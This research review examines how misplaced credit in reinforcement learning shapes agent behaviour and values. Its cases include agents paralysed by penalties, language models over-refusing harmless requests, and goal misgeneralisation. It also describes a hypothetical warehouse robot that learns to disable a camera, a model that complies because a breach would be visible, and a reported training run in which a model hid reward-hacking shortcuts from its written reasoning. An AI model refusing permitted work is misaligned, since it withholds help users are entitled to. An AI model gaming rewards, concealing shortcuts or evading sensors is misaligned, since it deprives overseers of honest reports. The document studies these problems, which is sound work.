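In the clearest example of paralysis, Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025, *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*) trained DQN agents to reach a goal on a small simulated island without stepping into the water. Stepping into the water brought a penalty and ended the episode, and only reaching the goal brought a reward. The agents learned low action-values for every square, safe or not. They moved back and forth between two or three squares near the start until the 100-step limit and did not reach the goal consistently.

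Agents that also received the distance to the nearest water learned low values for squares beside it and high values for squares further away, and they reached the goal. Mani and colleagues explain the difference by saying that early penalties made the agents without this information overestimate risk everywhere and explore less. They measured learned values rather than credit for each action, but the result is consistent with blame for falling into the water having spread to safe squares.

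One remedy is a second network that predicts how many steps separate a state from danger. It learns from data collected by earlier policies, which can include data from before the agent became too cautious. In four simulated tasks, including driving and handling a pen with a robot hand, agents generally learned faster and had fewer failures with this network than without it.

Staying still is not always a mistake. Even a perfectly informed agent will do nothing if the penalty for harm relative to doing nothing is large enough, as in the earlier treatment example. The action in the worked case has an expected harm of 0.4 on that measure, so the agent does nothing once the penalty's weight is above 0.5. *HASARD* (2025), a benchmark of visual tasks with hazards, multiplied the penalty for unsafe events by factors from 0.1 to 2 and found that agents that behaved more safely also earned less reward.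 This may be a reasonable tradeoff, so lower reward alone does not show that blame was misplaced.

Extra caution can lower an agent's return without making it safer. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared two rules that make actions less likely when a critic predicts they will be costly. One penalised all predicted cost, and the other penalised only the part that exceeded the agent's remaining safety budget. At the weight used in training, the first rule gave a lower return (0.633 against 0.769) and a slightly higher cost (1.833 against 1.750). The comparison did not test whether the critic predicted cost for the right actions.

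Language models can also learn to give safe but useless responses. *RLNVR* (2025) describes a model that received separate penalties for repetition, lack of variety, empty responses and other faults, which together could outweigh the usual positive reward of 0.1 to 0.8. The model began to echo its prompt, even though one of the penalties was for echoing. Its developers cut the penalties by 60% to 75% to rebalance them against the reward. This was an anecdote from development rather than a controlled test, and the developers did not measure the credit for each part of a response.

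### Penalties on correct steps

Failed language model runs contain a lot of correct work that could be penalised. *InT* (2026) located the first error in failed reasoning attempts and found that many correct steps often came before it. It also cites earlier findings that failed attempts are, on average, 10,000 to 15,000 tokens longer than successful ones. *R³L* (2026) addresses the problem by retrying a run from a chosen turn and leaving the part before that turn out of the update.

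*AdaStep* (2026) examined how credit is assigned in GiGPO, a relative of GRPO that also compares actions taken from the same state. In two runs of a shopping task, the agent reached the same product page and correctly clicked the requested flavour. Both runs succeeded, but one took 8 steps and the other took 23 because the agent browsed more pages after the click. The same click received credit of +3.33 in the short run and −1.51 in the long one.

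The sum of these two credits is still positive, so the pair of updates favours the correct click. In the paper's second example, four runs cleaned a pot in a household task that required cooling something, and only one run succeeded, because of actions it took later. Cleaning got +4.13 in that run and −0.74 in each of the others, a total of +1.91 for a step that did not help meet the cooling requirement. These examples show that credit can be wrong for single steps, but they do not show how often this happens or whether the agents went on to avoid useful steps.

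*My FAULT* (2026) compared penalties with an independent judgement across a much larger set of 648 failed runs, taken from training with GiGPO, GRPO and its own method. A separate language model, without access to the penalties or method names, chose the earliest step whose correction would most likely have saved each run. Under GRPO, blame could differ between steps only through an extra penalty for invalid actions. The reference labels are imperfect, since a second blind labelling of 48 runs agreed to within one step in only 75% of cases.

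An agent can still learn to take a correct step that is penalized in most failed runs. If the step raises the chance of success from 10% to 30%, most runs that include it still fail, but its average credit is positive. The agent is likely to learn to avoid the step when successes are so rare that early failures make it improbable before its benefit shows.

### Refusing harmless requests

Over-refusal, in which a language model declines a harmless request, resembles the beehive experiment because the model learns to avoid a feature that merely accompanied the danger. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, tested this by training models to refuse harmful requests and then removing the harmful part from those requests. For example, a request for help breaking into a filing cabinet and stealing documents became one about opening it legally and securely.

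A version of Llama 3 without safety training refused 3.63% of these harmless versions. After training on refusals alone, it refused all of them. Giving ordinary harmless examples 80% of the weight in training lowered the refusal rate only to 71.37%. Xue and colleagues then replaced about 22,000 of these ordinary examples with 248 made from the harmless parts of the harmful requests. The table compares the results on other tests.

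| Test | Before training | With ordinary harmless examples | With matched harmless examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics questions refused | 0% | 95.75% | 0.99% |
| Harmless requests refused in a test for over-refusal (OrBench-H) | 16.83% | 99.85% | 59.21% |
| Harmful requests answered (SorryBench) | 85.71% | 1.36% | 7.95% |

The matched examples helped because they showed the model the same wording without the harm, a comparison missing from the original training data. They also made the model slightly more willing to answer harmful requests. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) finds another shallow cue in the training answers, where the explicit statement of refusal contributes to false refusals separately from the explanation after it.

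The refusal figures in the table come from supervised training, in which the model imitates written answers and no algorithm assigns blame to actions. A model that learns from penalties could make the same mistake if it were penalised for answering harmful requests and rarely saw similar harmless ones. Once it refused all such requests, it would no longer produce the helpful answers that could earn a reward, a problem that supervised learning on a fixed dataset does not have.

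## Does misplaced blame change what an agent values?

Here, an agent's values are whatever it consistently pursues or avoids in new situations. This definition can be tested by watching behaviour, and it implies nothing about what the agent feels. An agent that stops opening one plant's relief valve after a few unlucky penalties has a bad habit. If it also consistently avoids opening relief valves at plants it has never seen, the penalties have changed its values.

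Experiments show that reinforcement learning can give an agent values its designers did not intend. Misplaced credit may contribute, but this is much less clear, because an agent can learn the wrong goal even when every action gets the right credit.

### The argument from shard theory

Shard theory, developed by Alex Turner, Quintin Pope and others, is an account of how people and trained agents acquire values. A shard is a set of computations that activate in certain contexts and helped obtain reward in the past. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* splits the theory into claims that can be judged one at a time.

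One argument, known by the slogan "reward is not the optimization target", is that a policy gradient does not, by default, produce an agent that tries to maximise reward. It strengthens whatever computations led to the credited actions. If engineers replaced the reward with a constant zero, some algorithms would stop changing the policy, and the agent would keep acting as it did before.

On this view, the resulting agent depends on the initial weights, the training tasks, the exploration method and the credit assignment procedure, as well as the reward function. Two credit assignment procedures could therefore strengthen different computations and produce agents with different values, even with the same reward.

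This could happen through a learned critic. Many algorithms give an action positive credit if it leads to a state that the critic rates more highly than the previous one. If the critic overrates unfamiliar states, the agent may learn to pursue states that bring no reward. An agent may also come to value steps that were only a means to reward. In the AdaStep example, cleaning a pot received positive credit overall although it did not help with the cooling task. An agent that often received such credit might clean pots in tasks that don't require it, but the example does not test this.

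*Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* also raises three objections to shard theory. Whatever the mechanism, training that keeps increasing reward may still lead to tampering with the reward itself. Some algorithms, such as MuZero, search for actions with a high predicted value, so they fit the picture of strengthened habits less well. Predictions that are both testable and surprising are also difficult to derive from the theory. This last objection is serious here because the claim that credit shapes values fits almost any result unless it specifies which credit errors produce which values.

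### Why unbiased methods should agree

The main counterargument is that unbiased credit rules share the same expected gradient. With a correct model, counterfactual credit and the return minus a baseline differ only in their noise. If the learning steps are small enough, the noise averages out, and agents trained with either rule from the same initial weights follow nearly the same path to nearly the same network. They therefore end up with the same values, even in situations that training never covered.

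With larger steps, a weaker version of the argument still applies. If there is a single best policy and both agents reach it, they behave alike in every situation that occurs in training.

The argument does not cover biased credit, such as credit from a hindsight model that is outdated or misses a confounder. It can also fail for unbiased credit when the optimiser rescales the updates. The widely used Adam optimiser divides each parameter's update by a running measure of its recent gradients, so noisier credit changes the relative size of the updates.

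Too little data can also make the agents differ, since an agent may stop trying an action before its early errors average out, as in the hot stove effect. Agents can also differ when a task has more than one stable solution. In the example of the two leaking tanks, a few noisy updates near the 95% threshold could lead one team to seal its tanks and another to let them keep leaking, even though both teams had the same reward and the same expected gradient.

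The remaining condition is that the tests resemble training. A definition of values in terms of new situations breaks this condition on purpose.

### Goals that training cannot tell apart

The best-known example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent receives a reward only for collecting a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) recounts that the agent learned to go to the end of the level rather than to collect the coin. Langosco and colleagues published the result in 2022 as an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues the wrong goal outside its training conditions.

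The reward in CoinRun was correct, and better credit for the agent's moves would not have solved the problem. Credit applies to an action, but the network also has to connect that action to features of the situation. Suppose the agent's preference for moving right is a weighted sum of two signals, one from the coin and one from the end wall, and the wall's signal is three times as strong. A policy gradient changes each weight in proportion to its signal, so the wall's weight grows three times as fast, and its contribution to the preference (weight times signal) grows nine times as fast. Perfect counterfactual credit multiplies both updates by the same number, so this ratio doesn't change.

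The two goals can be told apart only in situations where they lead to different behaviour. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) points out that when such situations are rare in training, a policy that pursues the wrong goal is close to optimal. If the coin were elsewhere in one level out of 1,000, and missing it reduced that level's return by 1, the wrong goal would lower the average return by only 0.001.

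In that case, the choice of credit rule could matter even without bias, because less noisy credit could help an agent learn the intended goal from rare evidence. Suppose luck unrelated to the coin adds noise with a standard deviation of 5 to every return. To meet the earlier standard of a two-standard-error gap, the agent would have to try each goal in 200 of the unusual levels, which would take about 400,000 levels in all. If a counterfactual method removed all of the luck, one unusual level would be enough, and these occur about once every 1,000 levels.

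*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* proposes changing the training objective rather than the credit rule. Ordinary training maximises the average return, whereas the proposed methods try to minimise the largest expected shortfall from the best achievable return. This gives more weight to rare situations where pursuing the wrong goal leads to poor results. Agents trained this way were more robust but still sometimes learned the wrong goal.

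### Values that outlast the task that taught them

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) measured values in much the same sense as the one used here. They trained agents to reach an object of a given colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross, then trained some of them again with a different object as the goal. Afterwards, they placed the agents in new mazes with two objects and recorded which one they reached first. They tested 276 pairs of objects, with 100 episodes for each pair.

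The agents' choices were fairly consistent, although nothing in training had required this. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted which object the agents chose more often in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. Shape usually influenced the choices more than colour did. Values from the first stage persisted after the second, even for features that the second goal did not have. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent learned to value the second goal's other feature much less than it otherwise would have.

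Brown and Young explain this with a simple model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Training raises the value of the goal object to a fixed level and divides the increase among its features. The table shows the model's results when that level is 1 and all features start at 0 and are equally easy to learn.

| Training goals, in order | Value of red | Value of cross shape | Value of ring shape |
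|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Red ring | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Red cross, then red ring | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Red ring, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

When the second stage begins in the third row, red already supplies half of the required value, so the ring shape gains only 0.25. The agent then values a red cross at 1.25 and a red ring at 1, so it still slightly prefers its old goal to its latest one.

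Early misplaced blame might persist in the same way. If an agent first learned to avoid a harmless feature that accompanied a danger, that avoidance would already keep it out of trouble, so it would learn little about the real danger from later penalties. This is an inference, because Brown and Young varied the goals and their order but not the credit rule. They trained every agent with PPO, a common policy gradient algorithm, and used only one random seed for each type of training. Order also explained only a small part of the variation, since a version of the model that ignored it predicted nearly as well.

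### When the reward itself is mistaken

An agent can also acquire the wrong values by learning from the wrong reward. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) studies systems that learn a reward function from comparisons between recorded runs. Reward confusion occurs when the learned function depends on a feature that merely accompanied success in the recordings.

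In three of the six tasks, the agent carries a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples while the agent moves and settles when it stops. In good recordings the agent stops at the goal, so still water predicts success. A learned reward function may then reward still water, which an agent can get by stopping anywhere.

In a test with 25 runs per method, the standard method failed in six. The researchers' new method, which chooses informative comparisons and ranks the runs, failed in two, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08). Some runs of the standard method still failed with six times as many comparisons as the new method used, and its results became as consistent as the new method's only with ten times as many.

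Chen and colleagues limited low-scoring runs to a tenth of the recordings, to imitate settings where failures have serious consequences. Records of real harm are likely to be scarce for the same reason, so they may contain few cases where the harm and whatever usually accompanies it occur separately.

Even with exact credit assignment, the agent in these experiments would still have learned to stop in the wrong place, because the credit would have been based on the wrong reward. The final behaviour alone doesn't show whether the reward or the credit assignment was at fault. Replaying a few actions would distinguish the two, provided the replay reports both the learned reward and the true one.

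### Staying away from harm instead of preventing it

Penalties meant to teach an agent not to cause harm could instead teach it to be elsewhere when harm occurs. Suppose a warehouse robot chooses each hour whether to stay away from a loading bay, work there carefully or work there carelessly. Someone gets hurt in 20% of the hours when the robot stays away or works carefully, and in 40% when it works carelessly. The reward is −1 for any hour with an injury, wherever the robot was.

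Suppose also that the robot has been careless in 90% of its hours at the bay, and that the critic's inputs include the robot's location but not how carefully it worked. The critic learns to predict −0.38 for working at the bay and −0.2 for staying away.

| Action | Correct credit relative to staying away | Credit from the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Work carefully | 0 | −0.18 |
| Work carelessly | −0.2 | −0.18 |

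The robot learns to avoid the bay but nothing about being careful. It may later stay outside even when it could stop a falling crate by entering. An agent that had learned to avoid causing injuries would also have no reason to enter, so staying outside in this case doesn't reveal the error. The test is whether the robot avoids the bay when careful work there is useful and adds no risk.

Learning to avoid recorded harm is a different mistake, and exact credit can make it worse. Suppose the robot is penalised only if a camera records the injury. For a careless robot at the bay, working carefully would raise the expected reward by 0.2, while disabling the camera would raise it by 0.4. A perfect counterfactual method would therefore give more credit to disabling the camera, and the robot might learn to do so sooner than it would from noisier credit.

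Both warehouse cases are inferences from how credit works, not experimental results. There is some evidence that a language model's compliance can depend on what others will see. OpenAI published reasoning in which a model considered breaking an instruction not to run code, noted that the breach would be visible, and decided to comply. The example does not show that a misplaced penalty produced this reasoning.

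### Pressure on the written reasoning

Google measured the effects of a training run that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. If that pressure penalised mentions of reward hacking, it penalised the model for describing its shortcuts rather than for taking them. The run did not test counterfactual credit assignment.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes a small training run that did not contribute to any production model. During training, the frequency of words associated with reward hacking fell by 61%, while features of the model's solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

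If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Shortcuts the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. The 61% drop in wording would then greatly overstate the improvement, because most of the drop would come from the model writing less about shortcuts it still took.

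In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden, the model wrote about shortcuts roughly as often at the end as at the start. This suggests that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions of shortcuts, but it does not show that the pressure caused the rise in shortcuts themselves.

*Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* offers a general explanation for such effects. Written reasoning becomes less informative when a penalty on the text conflicts with what the model needs to write to earn its reward. In one test, a length penalty led a model tracking coin flips to use abbreviations that readers could no longer interpret with confidence. In Google's run, if shortcuts earned reward and mentioning them was penalised, the model could do best by taking them without saying so.

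The Gemini figures come from the training run itself, so they don't show whether the model would conceal other things in new situations. They show that its behaviour changed in a way that resembles "avoid recorded harm", but not that its values changed.

### How to compare credit rules

None of the studies described here compares credit rules by the values they produce. Brown and Young call other algorithms, particularly those that learn action-values, an important next step. Their mazes would suit a direct comparison.

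Each training maze could contain an object that causes a penalty several steps after the agent touches it, usually with a harmless object of another shape beside it. All agents would start from the same weights and train with the same reward, optimiser and number of steps. One group would learn from the return minus a baseline, and others from a hindsight method, a learned critic or replays with the same random events. In further groups, the researchers would deliberately move 10%, 30% or 50% of the harmful object's blame to the harmless one. They would use replays during training to measure how far each group's credit was from the correct value.

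The researchers would then stop all learning and place the agents in new mazes where the two objects stood apart. Some mazes would offer a reward next to the harmless object, to test whether agents would give up the reward to avoid the object. In others, the agent could prevent a harm by approaching the harmless object, or cause a harm that no sensor would record. The researchers should compare only agents with similar training returns, because otherwise a difference in choices might just reflect how much each agent had learned.

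If the shared gradient determines what agents value, agents trained with unbiased credit should make the same choices after enough training with small steps. Shard theory suggests that agents would avoid the harmless object more as more blame shifted to it, even if their returns were equal. If avoidance depended mainly on the objects' shapes, the network's biases would matter more than the credit rule.

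The test would need many random seeds. If 50% of agents learned to avoid the harmless object under one rule and 70% did under another, each rule would need about 46 agents for the gap to exceed two standard errors.

A version of this test for language models should start every group from the same fine-tuned model. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* found that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seem to come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, not from later stages such as reinforcement learning. The paper does not extend this finding to other models. Where it holds, changing the credit rule may have little effect on those properties, and the test would need more agents to detect the effect.
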